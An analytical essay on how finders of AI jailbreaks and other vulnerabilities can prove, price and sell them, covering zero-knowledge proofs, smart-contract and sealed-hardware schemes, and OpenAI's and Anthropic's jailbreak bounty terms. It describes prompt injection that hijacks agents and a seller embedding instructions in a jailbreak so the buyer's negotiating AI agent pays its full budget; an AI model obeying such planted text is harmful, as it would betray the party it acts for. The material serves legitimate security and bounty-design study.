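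*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) was the first prominent use of this method for a new result. The researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with fewer resources than earlier methods. They wanted to warn people without publishing the attack, and they were not asking for payment. Their proof used a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which can prove that an ordinary program ran correctly on a secret input, in this case their design for a central part of the attack. The program tested the design on 9,024 random cases, counted the resources it used and published upper limits on them.

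Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result. Its *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that Google's test program did not check that each operation in the secret design was of a permitted type, so an invalid code could make the program carry out an operation without counting it. A second bug allowed steps that no quantum computer can perform. The forged proof passed Google's verification, even though it was for a design that supposedly used none of the most resource-intensive operations. Google's designs needed more than two million of them. Google's scientific claims still stand, and the company has fixed the program.

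The cryptography worked as intended, proving that someone had run the program and obtained that output, but a bug in the program made the output unreliable. A dishonest finder could exploit a similar bug to collect a reward for a flaw that does not exist. Trail of Bits discovered the problem because Google had published its test program, so a developer that plans to pay rewards based on such proofs would benefit from publishing its own program and inviting attacks on it.

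The proving software can also have bugs. In *Arguzz*, Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs across three of them. One of the bugs earned a $50,000 bounty. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports another 14, all since fixed. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines errors in compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. These errors can cause a zkVM to prove something other than what the programmer wrote. The paper also cites the payment system Payy, which lost about $1.9 million in September 2026 through a bug in the proof software it relied on.

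Jailbreaks are harder to prove in this way than memory errors. The finder needs the model's weights to compute the proof, which rules out most commercial models unless the developer helps. The computation is also very large. The OpenSSL proof involved about 17 billion multiplications, and a model with eight billion parameters needs roughly that many to produce two words. Specialised methods are much faster. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. The finder would still have to define success precisely enough for a program to check, and "gives materially useful instructions for a weapon" is too vague, unlike "writes outside its memory". The finder could reveal the model's answers and hide only the jailbreak, if the answers do not show how the jailbreak works.

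A proof also doesn't settle the price. In the earlier example, it could raise the claim's value to the developer from $15,000 to nearly $50,000, if the developer also trusts the finder to deliver. But the developer can still offer $5,000, and it now knows there is something for its own staff to find.

### Contracts that pay automatically

Once a finder has proved that an exploit exists, the finder and the buyer still have to exchange it for money, and neither wants to go first. Zero-knowledge contingent payments solve this with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed conditions. The finder encrypts the exploit, sends the encrypted file to the buyer, and proves that the file contains a working exploit and that a key with a given hash will open it. The buyer locks the payment in a contract that pays whoever publishes that key. The finder has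 to publish the key to collect the money, which lets the buyer open the file.

In 2016, Gregory Maxwell paid 0.1 bitcoin for a sudoku solution this way. A year later, Campanelli and colleagues showed that a dishonest buyer could manipulate the proof's setup and learn part of the solution without paying. Later designs can avoid that weakness, but the exchange still requires a zero-knowledge proof of the finding, with all the difficulties described above.

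When the vulnerable program is itself a smart contract, its owner can build the bounty into it, as *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian, Tramèr and Juels, 2018) proposed. Several teams independently write versions of the same contract, and the system runs them side by side. If an input makes them give different results, at least one version has a bug, so the system stops normal operation and pays the bounty to whoever submitted the input. A bug in one version is enough to earn the bounty, but a thief needs an input that makes every version fail in the same way. The system pays without anyone judging the report, so no one can refuse to pay.

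The finder's main risk is that someone watching the network will copy the submission and file it first. Hydra hides a claim until the blockchain has recorded it. The owner has to pay for several versions of the same program, which is reasonable for short contracts that hold a lot of money. Breidenbach and colleagues used Hydra to build a digital token and a simple game. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes another approach, in which the finder proves that a secret sequence of transactions would drain a contract and reveals only the state of the accounts before and after.

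Hydra does not work for language models. Two independently trained models give different answers to almost everything, so a difference between their answers is not evidence of a flaw. A contract that pays for a jailbreak would have to rely on a tester's report or a zero-knowledge proof.

### AI agents that forget

Each of these methods proves a specific claim that the parties chose in advance. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) points out that a buyer may choose the wrong claim. For example, a buyer who learns that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. The paper favors letting the buyer's representative inspect everything being sold, then forget it if the two sides cannot agree.

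Their proposal relies on a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that runs a program while hiding its data from the machine's owner. The hardware also signs a statement, called an attestation, of which program it is running, so each side can check the program before giving it anything secret. The seller gives an AI agent the finding and the lowest acceptable price, and the buyer gives another agent a budget. Inside the environment, the seller's agent shows the finding to the buyer's agent and they bargain. If they agree, the program releases the finding and the payment. Otherwise, it deletes everything and the human buyer learns only that there was no deal. The buyer therefore cannot keep using a finding without paying for it, as the first firm in Anton and Yao's 1994 model could do with an invention it had seen.

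The price then depends on what each side would get without a deal. Let the finding be worth V to the buyer, and suppose the seller could get a fraction α of that elsewhere. Without a deal the seller has αV and the buyer has nothing. With a deal at price P, the seller gains P − αV and the buyer gains V − P. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the two split the total gain equally, so

P − αV = V − P, and therefore P = (1 + α)V/2.

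The finder gets (1 + α)/2 of the finding's value, where α is the fraction of that value the finder could get elsewhere. If a jailbreak is worth $50,000 to the developer and α is 0.2, the finder could get $10,000 elsewhere. A deal with the developer creates another $40,000 of value, which the two split equally, so the price is $30,000 and the developer keeps $20,000.

The sealed environment prevents theft, but the equal split is an assumption. A large company may be able to insist on more than half when the seller is a stranger with no other customer. In the model, the buyer also gets nothing if talks fail, which is too pessimistic for a developer with its own testers. If those testers have a 40% chance of finding the same jailbreak in time, walking away is worth $20,000 to the developer. The deal then creates only $20,000 for the two to share, and the price falls to $20,000.

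The agents will also make mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues consider a buyer's agent that tries to pay the right price but errs at random in either direction. If findings are worth anything from zero to $50,000 and α is again 0.2, the buyer still profits on average as long as no error exceeds $20,000. Capping the agent's budget at $30,000 raises the tolerable error to $30,000. They conclude that the scheme is robust to flawed agents. That somewhat overstates how well it works for finders, because the seller's agent rejects any underpayment, so half of the good deals in this example fall through.

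Jailbreaks are riskier to show to the buyer's agent than most inventions, because the agent is probably a language model and a jailbreak is a text designed to make language models misbehave. A dishonest seller could include instructions to pay the full budget. The cap limits the loss, but it would be safer not to let the agent read the jailbreak. An ordinary program can run the jailbreak on the target model, count the successful answers and pay according to a fixed scale. An AI agent is more useful for findings that somebody has to read and evaluate, such as a long report on a model's laboratory skills.

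It is also unclear whether current models would behave as the theory requires. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to act as a seller's agent and scored how much each revealed about ten inventions, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). With no claim of security, the average was 0.30. Telling the models, without evidence, that they were in a trusted execution environment raised it to 0.45. A successful attestation barely changed the average (0.47), but some models moved sharply in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o revealed about 71% less than before. When the attestation failed, all ten models revealed less and the average fell to 0.09.

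The models therefore responded sensibly to warnings about the environment's security but inconsistently to assurances that it was secure, and the scheme needs them to speak freely when it is. The test used simulated attestations on ordinary servers, and developers have released stronger models since. A seller can also avoid much of the problem by instructing the agent to disclose everything and having separate software check the attestation first. *awesome ndai*, an online reading list, collects tutorials and test environments, and Bottazzi and Park made a prototype that matched people by their private profiles, but neither is a working market for security findings.

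### How much the hardware can protect

Secrets inside the hardware are safe only while stealing them costs more than they are worth. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among machines run by several companies, so that any k of them together could recover it but fewer could not. If k companies conspire, they are caught with probability p_k and each then loses C in penalties and lost business. If they escape, each gets an equal share of V. A conspiracy does not pay if

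(1 − p_k)V/k ≤ p_kC, which means V ≤ kC × p_k/(1 − p_k).

(One line in the paper's appendix has p_k where 1 − p_k belongs, but its final formula agrees with this one.) They assume that larger conspiracies are much easier to detect, with p_k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^γ), where p is the chance of catching a single company and γ is greater than 1. With p = 0.5%, γ = 2 and k = 3, the chance of detection is 4.4%, and V can be up to about 0.138C. They estimate C at $7.5 billion by assuming that a cloud company would lose its entire confidential-computing business, so the limit on V is about $1 billion.

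That would be more than enough for any jailbreak, but they call their own assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and a modest service for finders would be much smaller than five cloud giants. If each company had only $1 million to lose, three of them could protect about $138,000. One company alone could protect about $5,000, far too little for a $50,000 jailbreak. If the chance of catching a single company were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, three could protect only about $13,500. The proposal lets a seller with a more valuable secret disclose only the part that the hardware can protect, but a single jailbreak usually can't be split up that way.

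Recent attacks make the low detection rates more plausible. In 2025 Jalen Chuang, Daniel Genkin and colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD hardware that uses a cheap device to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The attackers could also extract the keys that sign attestations, so a dishonest owner could make an unprotected machine look sealed to someone checking it remotely. Two other attacks that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked in a similar way on older memory.

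All three require physical access to the machine, so a finder should never accept a sealed environment on the developer's premises. Some companies are developing ways to prove that a machine is in a guarded data centre, which Stephenson and colleagues also recommend. The finder would then have to trust the data centre's staff, who have less to gain from a jailbreak than the developer buying it.

### Hosted and open-weight models

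Most valuable jailbreaks target hosted models, which run on the developer's servers. A finder who demonstrates one sends its full text to the developer, who is also the buyer and can log it. Having the buyer watch on the finder's own laptop, as in Miller's procedure, does not prevent this because the text still goes to the developer's servers. A trusted tester who uses the ordinary service would also reveal the text to the developer.

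The finder has probably sent the jailbreak to the developer many times while working on it. The jailbreak may be in the developer's logs among millions of other conversations, and the developer doesn't know which one matters. But if the finder emails to say "I have a universal jailbreak" from the address on their account, the developer will know where to look. A finder who hopes to bargain may therefore have less of a secret than they think.

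Open-weight models avoid this problem because the buyer and seller can run a copy on neutral hardware without the developer seeing anything. But anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so its developer has little reason to pay much for a jailbreak. A finder can still use open models to advertise a jailbreak to the developer of a hosted model. If the jailbreak defeats several open models in a supervised test, that developer has some reason to think it may work on the hosted model too, though hosted services often add filters that open models lack.

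A direct test would require the developer of a hosted model to put a copy inside sealed hardware that the developer does not control. This looks technically possible. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes running models in trusted execution environments to protect both users' data and the model's weights, and a draft report from NIST, the US standards agency, covers similar protection for AI workloads in the cloud. The copy would need to include the product's filters, because a jailbreak that works on the model alone may fail against the product. The developer would also have to go without logs of the test and trust the hardware with weights worth far more than any jailbreak.

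Few developers would do all this for one stranger who claims to have a finding. The cost per finding would fall if a developer set up the environment once and let every finder use it under the same published rules and prices.

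## How a bounty programme works, from rules to payment

In a bounty programme, a developer offers to pay for reports before it has seen any. In the $50,000 example, a finder who disclosed first had no claim on the developer afterwards, but a finder who reports to a bounty programme can at least point to a published rule. The developer can make this offer to thousands of strangers at little risk because it pays only after checking their reports.

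How well a bounty programme protects the finder depends on how its rules are worded. A company that promises $50,000 for any input that passes a stated test has little room to refuse payment once someone produces one. But if it promises up to $50,000 for reports it considers valuable, the finder is hardly better off than with no programme at all. Real programmes combine firm promises with company discretion.

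OpenAI makes firmer promises in its bounty for biological jailbreaks than most bounty programmes do. The bounty began in July 2025 with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which sought a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical hazards. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the ten questions and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that cleared all ten with several different prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, had five questions and again offered $25,000 for the first success. In July 2026 OpenAI made the bounty a standing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

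### Deciding what counts

The GPT-5.5 round covered only universal jailbreaks on biology, and only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's programming app. A jailbreak that worked on the same model in another OpenAI product did not qualify, however dangerous the answers. The developer alone sets the scope and can change it. After 27 July 2026 only the newer GPT-5.6 counted, so anyone still working on GPT-5.5 had to start again. They had fair warning, since Cyber Security News (2026) had reported in the spring that testing would end that day.

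OpenAI also decides who may take part. It invites people from a list of trusted biology testers and reviews applications from others, who give their name, affiliation and experience. Someone who already has a working jailbreak must persuade OpenAI to admit them before the $50,000 offer applies.

In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty, which has a much wider scope but excludes jailbreaks. It covers attacks in which text from an outsider hijacks someone's AI agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's own secrets and ways to evade account bans. For anything else, OpenAI will consider a reward case by case if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The company's reason, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, is that the programme rewards bug fixes,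 not "requests for general product improvements". According to Help Net Security, issues that are easy to find or already widely known do not qualify.

Requiring reported flaws to have a discrete fix makes the programme easier to run. But it means that someone who shows that an agent fails in a way nobody knows how to repair has a weaker claim to payment than someone who reports a smaller flaw with an obvious fix.

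Anthropic's programme is the closest equivalent to OpenAI's biology bounty. Anthropic (2024) offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for a round that tested new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ended on 18 May 2025. Under its March 2026 terms, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Accepted participants can report at any time and get free access to a model with the latest filters. In July 2026 Anthropic also opened a programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It runs on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many companies.

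Other large developers had narrower offers when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven of them in July 2025. Google's abuse programme accepted reports of attacks that manipulate a model through its input, recover its training data or steal the model, but excluded jailbreaks. Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security. The institute found no bounty for universal jailbreaks at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Microsoft, which the institute did not include, had a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems in 2025. Piao and colleagues counted more AI-related updates to Microsoft's policy than to any other vendor's.

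None of these scopes clearly covers dangerous-capability findings. Researchers who do that work are usually paid through evaluation contracts, if at all. Someone who finds a jailbreak that the model's developer excludes from its bounty may be able to sell it to a third party such as Mozilla's 0DIN.

### What 264 AI vendors accept

Most AI companies have no written rule about jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues took 264 AI vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner and searched bounty platforms, standard contact files and the web for each vendor's disclosure policy. They sorted every passage about AI vulnerabilities by subject. To check their method, two of them separately sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also used archived pages to trace how the policies had changed up to August 2025.

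They found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 of the 264 vendors (36%). About 40% ran a bounty programme, and 16% had a policy for accepting reports but did not pay for them. The other 21 vendors gave only an email address or something similar. Only 48 of the 264 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The acceptance rates for each kind of finding come from these 48 policies, most of which mention only a few kinds, so each rate is based on a small number of policies.

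| Kind of finding | Times mentioned | Times in scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its weights) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false statements by a model) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

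The 27% for jailbreaks therefore represents three vendors, or about 1% of the whole sample. One more acceptance would have raised it to 36%. The counts also leave out private programmes, and a vendor may accept a type of report that its policy does not mention. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has fixed a prompt injection although its policy does not mention AI vulnerabilities. The study can show what a finder could expect from reading the rules, but not how often vendors reject the reports they receive.

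Vendors most readily accept AI findings that they describe by the damage done. If an attacker reads another customer's files, the vendor cares little whether the attacker tricked a database or a chatbot. Vendors disagree much more about findings named for the technique or the model's behaviour. They have also tended to act late. In 2016, researchers published an attack that copied a model by using its answers, but no vendor in the sample explicitly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

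### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues also recorded why vendors exclude AI findings, including jailbreaks. Eight vendors said the findings had no demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said such findings are hard to reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem.

Google's version of the impact argument is that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session". This makes sense for account security, where the concern is one user harming another, and for jailbreaks that only make a chatbot swear. It fails when the user is the attacker, because the victim may never have used the chatbot. The Spanish security researcher Chema Alonso makes this point in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), arguing that a jailbreak can give an attacker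 a frontier model as a malicious collaborator. He welcomes Anthropic's cyber programme for treating jailbreaks as serious findings when OpenAI's ChatGPT bounty still excluded them.

OpenAI has relied more on the argument about fixes. As of November 2025, its security bounty policy excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Piao and colleagues reply that such statements suggest vendors are selling products they admit they can never fix, or at least not directly. They compare this with the early software industry, which shipped insecure products and relied on later versions and add-on defences.

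OpenAI's own biology bounty is good evidence against the claim that jailbreaks do not suit bounties. The company defined success, limited the bounty to a subject where the harm could be severe, and offered money. This does not show that it could do the same for every kind of jailbreak. Rewarding anything that gets a model to break a content rule would bring in many trivial reports that somebody would have to read. Excluding those jailbreaks from a bounty is easier to defend than excluding ones that give real help with an attack.

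Self-interest may also explain part of the pattern. Nine of the ten mentions of model extraction, which takes the vendor's own property, are in scope, compared with only three of the eleven mentions of jailbreaks, which often harm other people. But vendors also protect customers' data, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of biological jailbreaks, whose victims would mostly be outsiders, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

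The gap is widest for ordinary harmful content. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents in the study, but only about 5% of vendors accept reports of them. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least monitor such problems and share data with outside researchers, though they do not conclude that bounties should cover them all. The incident figures come largely from news coverage, which probably overstates the share of visible harms like misinformation.

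### Permission to test

A bounty programme's safe harbour gives finders permission to test. OpenAI's November 2025 policy authorised anyone who followed its rules to test the products in scope, and promised them protection. The same protection covered research on model safety issues, including jailbreaks, although OpenAI would not normally pay for them. On paper, good-faith jailbreak testers therefore had more protection from OpenAI than its usage rules alone would suggest.

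OpenAI's rules require testers to report what they find promptly and use only their own accounts unless the company agrees otherwise. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it at once and delete their copies. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules with several additions. One addition, according to ITPro, is that any account used as a victim in a test must belong to the researcher, so someone who wants to show that an agent can be hijacked has to set up both the attack and the target.

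OpenAI also requires disclosure to be "unconditional" and withdraws safe harbour from anyone who uses threats or extortion to get a response. These terms protect the company from cases like Uber's, but they also make honest bargaining risky for the finder. A finder who offers a hash and a supervised demonstration but withholds the jailbreak until the developer signs a contract is making disclosure conditional. OpenAI might well accept such a proposal in private, but a cautious finder could not count on the safe harbour while making it. In practice, the finder has to disclose first and rely on the published terms.

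Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause, which protects people who look for flaws, in 67% of the 48 policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the policies that do not. Vague wording can weaken this protection. One policy strictly prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which an unfriendly reader could apply to almost any jailbreak.

The developer is the first to judge whether a tester followed the rules, and its promise covers only its own conduct. When a test involves connections between OpenAI's products and other companies' tools, OpenAI requires the tester to follow those companies' terms too, and it cannot waive the companies' right to complain.

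### Checking a report against preset questions

For the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI defined success as one prompt that gets the model to answer all five biology questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. These conditions prevent likely disputes when reviewers triage a report. Requiring the same prompt to work on every question avoids debate over whether a trick for a single question is universal. Starting from a clean chat rules out help from earlier messages that the reviewer might not see. The moderation condition ensures that the attack gets past the whole product, including any monitoring around the model.

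This is close to the test contract described earlier, except that OpenAI runs the official test instead of an independent laboratory. The finder can run most of the test before submitting, so they have a good idea whether the jailbreak will pass.

The more questions a test has, the more reliable a jailbreak must be to pass it. Suppose a prompt gets a satisfactory answer 90% of the time and each question is independent of the others. It has a 59% chance of passing five questions in a single run (0.9⁵) and a 35% chance of passing ten. The five-question test is therefore considerably easier to pass if the questions are equally hard. OpenAI's published terms do not specify how many runs a reviewer will allow, which could matter as much as the number of questions.

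A short list also carries a risk for the developer. Participants who know the five questions can tune a prompt to them, so the developer might pay for a universal jailbreak and receive a prompt that fails on other questions. The developer could withhold some questions, but participants could then no longer check their own work before submitting. Anthropic shares its questions with accepted participants, who sign an agreement not to reveal them.

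Someone must judge whether the model's answers qualify for a bounty. In its first test, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model gave a detailed answer to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 participants managed this in more than 3,000 hours of work. The company's present terms give it more discretion. It pays only for substantial amounts of harmful information, as judged by its "sole criteria and discretion", and it grades answers against an internal rubric, so participants cannot work out their payment from the number of questions answered.

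Fixed tasks still leave room for judgement, as Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 shows. Participants had to get through eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams did so, out of 339 participants. One team used a universal jailbreak, two used several separate jailbreaks, and the fourth used what the judges called a "borderline-universal" jailbreak. All four had clearly passed the levels, but the judges had to decide how universal each method was.

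The Safety Bug Bounty cannot use preset questions because the finder chooses what to attack. OpenAI instead requires an agent hijack to work at least half the time. An attack with a 20% success rate would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 2,000 agents if someone planted the hostile text on a web page that 10,000 agents read.

Triage staff at OpenAI can also move a report between the Safety and Security programmes, and the finder has no say in the decision. The choice may change the payment considerably. SecurityWeek puts the Safety programme's maximum at $7,500, while the Security programme's is now $172,000 with bonuses, after an increase that Pogorelec reported in November 2026.

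### Duplicates and the race to be first

The April terms offered the $25,000 only for the first universal jailbreak. If three people had equally good jailbreaks and an equal chance of reporting first, each could expect about $8,300 from that prize on average. OpenAI could choose to give the other two smaller awards. Reserving the full prize for the first report encourages people to report early, which is useful when a flaw is dangerous, but it gives them less reason to keep looking once they suspect that somebody has already won.

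When the programme became permanent, OpenAI changed the wording. It now offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak", without repeating that only the first one counts. OpenAI presumably means to pay for later jailbreaks that are different enough, since a permanent programme would make little sense if it closed after one success, but it has not published how different they must be. Anthropic pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, which raises the same question. For example, two prompts may express the same idea in entirely different words, or use different ideas that a single new filter would stop.

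Duplicate reports are easier to recognise in ordinary software because they usually lead to the same line of code. With a jailbreak, the developer decides what the underlying flaw is, and only the developer has seen all the earlier reports.

Credit can depend on the developer's decisions too. Under its 2025 security policy, OpenAI promised to credit the first person to report a unique vulnerability if the report led to a change in code or configuration. It made no such promise for flaws it accepted as real but chose not to fix. But under its separate policy on public vulnerability listings, OpenAI will name the reporter in any published advisory on request.

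### Severity and payment

After accepting a report as new and valid, the developer rates how serious the problem is. For its security programme, OpenAI started from the standard scale of Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme, but kept the right to change the priority and the reward at its "sole discretion". It promised a detailed explanation to anyone whose report it downgraded. The finder can check that explanation for errors, but OpenAI decides whether to correct them.

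Developers have no established scale for rating jailbreaks, but they are working on one. Anthropic said after the Fable 5 episode that a shared standard would help developers triage new findings. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's draft, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how widely it does so, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it.

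In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own draft framework for grading jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the framework scores capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three, then combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how much the other scores can raise the rating. For example, if a jailbreak gets a model to flood a website with traffic, the gain is zero because criminals can already hire that attack cheaply, and the jailbreak is not severe however easy it is to use. The draft covers only cyberattacks, is open for comment until 21 December, and comes with advice not to rely on it yet.

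A common scale would give finders a standard to cite when they dispute a rating, and would let them compare ratings across companies. The developer would still have some discretion, because someone has to decide what attackers can already do elsewhere, and the answer changes over time. SecurityBrief UK describes an example from Anthropic's draft in which a jailbreak that identified a certain software flaw would have given attackers a major advantage before the flaw was publicly disclosed, but would add nothing now. A developer that takes three months to grade a report could therefore end up paying less for it. Programmes could prevent this by grading every finding as of the day it arrived.

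The programme then uses the rating to set a payment. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid the same rates as for conventional vulnerabilities, nine paid more for most AI vulnerabilities than for conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme's top reward for an AI vulnerability exceeded its top reward for a conventional one.

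Advertised maximums are a poor guide to what most people receive. A few days after the Safety Bug Bounty opened, DIGIT counted two rewards in it, averaging $500. It put the average reward in the Security programme at $590.95 over three months. Anthropic's February 2025 challenge paid $55,000 in all, shared by only four teams. The Decoder's *Claude Jailbreak results are in, and the hackers won* (2025) cites the company's estimate that participants spent 3,700 hours on the challenge, which works out to about $15 an hour across all participants.

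OpenAI's $50,000 is more certain than an "up to" figure because a jailbreak either clears the challenge or does not. But a prompt that gets answers to only four of the five questions may earn a smaller award "at our discretion", which could mean $20,000 or nothing. The GPT-5 round offered more certainty, since a team that needed several prompts to clear all ten questions could claim a fixed $10,000. The GPT-5.5 terms listed no such prize. OpenAI could restore some certainty by posting an amount for each question answered beyond, say, the second.

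### Limits on publication

Programmes usually restrict what a finder may publish, and private programmes are the strictest. Under its public security policy, OpenAI asked finders to keep the details confidential until it authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of the report, so a finder could expect to publish eventually. Participants in the biology programme sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). For the GPT-5.5 round, the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and the announced terms gave no end date for it.

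Anthropic lets participants say that its programme exists and that they take part. Without permission, they may not reveal the test questions, details of the filters or any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". The terms also allow Anthropic to use, share or publish everything that participants submit to its products in connection with the programme, indefinitely and "without further obligation". If Anthropic decides that a jailbreak is too narrow to deserve a reward, it can still train a filter on it, and the finder cannot publish it without permission. As in Arrow's problem, the buyer can use the information without paying for it, but here the finder has agreed to this in writing.

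Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. A biological jailbreak could help someone cause terrible harm while it still works, and the test questions show which topics the developer fears most. Even after a fix, a published jailbreak may teach others how to write a variant, which is less often true of a patched software bug. These reasons support long delays and careful editing, but not obviously a permanent ban on saying anything about the method, or on reporting that a jailbreak existed and took three months to fix.

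Anthropic is stricter about disclosure when it reports flaws that Claude finds in other companies' software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that from January 2027 those companies will have 30 days before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw, down from 90, partly because another AI model is increasingly likely to find the same one. Jailbreaks may differ from software flaws in how safely they can be published, but others can rediscover them too. Participants in Anthropic's own programme have no deadline that they can enforce.

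Finders sign the NDA when they join, well before they learn whether a jailbreak will earn anything. After that, they cannot publish the jailbreak for credit instead, so a developer can grade a report harshly without worrying that the jailbreak will appear online. Whether developers still treat finders fairly depends largely on how much they care about receiving future reports. The ban on revealing communications weakens that incentive too, because a participant who thinks OpenAI has wrongly refused payment cannot publish the correspondence for other finders to judge.

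## Setting the reward and handling the reports

OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, but a researcher still has to decide whether looking for one is worth the time. Suppose a few weeks of work would give a 5% chance of finding one, and someone who finds one has a 60% chance of being the first to report it. On average, the search then earns

0.05 × 0.60 × $50,000 = $1,500.

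An average payout of $1,500 covers 30 hours of work at $50 an hour. Anyone who expects the search to take longer would lose money on average, but might still do it for the practice, the credit or a safer model. The risk is also large, since 97 of every 100 such searches earn nothing.

Duplicate reports reduce what a search is worth to the researcher. If the chance of being first falls from 60% to 30%, the search is worth $750, and the developer would have to raise the reward to $100,000 to bring it back to $1,500. If reviewers wrongly reject one good report in five, the search loses another fifth of its value.

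The chance of being first depends mostly on how many other people are looking. The table below assumes that there is one jailbreak to find, each researcher independently has a 5% chance of finding it, and all who find it are equally likely to report it first.

| Researchers looking | Chance that anyone finds it | Chance that a finder is first | Average earnings per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 90% | $2,260 |
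| 23 | 69% | 60% | $1,510 |
| 45 | 90% | 40% | $1,000 |
| 99 | 99% | 20% | $500 |

If the search costs each researcher $1,000, about 45 should join, because with more than that the average earnings would no longer cover the cost. Doubling the reward to $100,000 would raise that number to about 99, but the developer's chance of receiving the jailbreak would rise only from 90% to 99%, and most of the additional work would produce duplicates. A higher reward helps more if the product has many different flaws, or if the money attracts better researchers as well as more of them.

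### A reward that rises until someone claims it

A developer rarely knows how hard its flaws are to find, so it may set a fixed reward too low to interest anyone or much higher than necessary. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed a reward that starts small, grows until someone reports a flaw, and then drops back to its starting level. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) points out that this is a kind of auction, in which a single buyer raises the price until one of many sellers accepts. It reverses the Dutch auction, in which a seller lowers the price until one of many buyers accepts.

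In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100 and grows by a dollar an hour. The paper's text gives a dollar a day, but its calculations use hours. A serious flaw earns the full reward and a minor defect earns a tenth of it. Someone who reports a minor defect after ten hours gets $11, and the reward returns to $100. After 14 days without another report, it reaches $436. A trusted third party checks and grades the reports and pays the testers, so the company cannot falsely call a report a duplicate. Ozment prefers this format to sealed bids because the company always has an offer open. With periodic bidding, a tester might sell a flaw to criminals while waiting for the next round.

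A tester who has found a flaw may gain by delaying the report. Suppose the reward for a jailbreak starts at $5,000 and rises by $500 a day, and there is a 2% chance each day that someone else will report the same one. Waiting another day adds $500 but means an average loss of 2% of the current reward, so the tester does best to report when the reward reaches $25,000 (500/0.02), after 40 days. If the daily risk is 5%, the tester should report at $10,000, after ten days. Competition therefore saves the developer money and shortens the time that users are exposed. Reports of other flaws add to the tester's risk, because each one resets the reward.

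The developer can shorten the wait by starting higher or raising the reward more slowly. But a slow rise also takes longer to attract people who haven't begun to look. Ozment recommends a high initial reward, since testers have to learn how a product works before they can find anything in it. He also recommends that the company commit to a minimum budget or duration and place the money in escrow, so that testers know their effort in learning the product won't be wasted.

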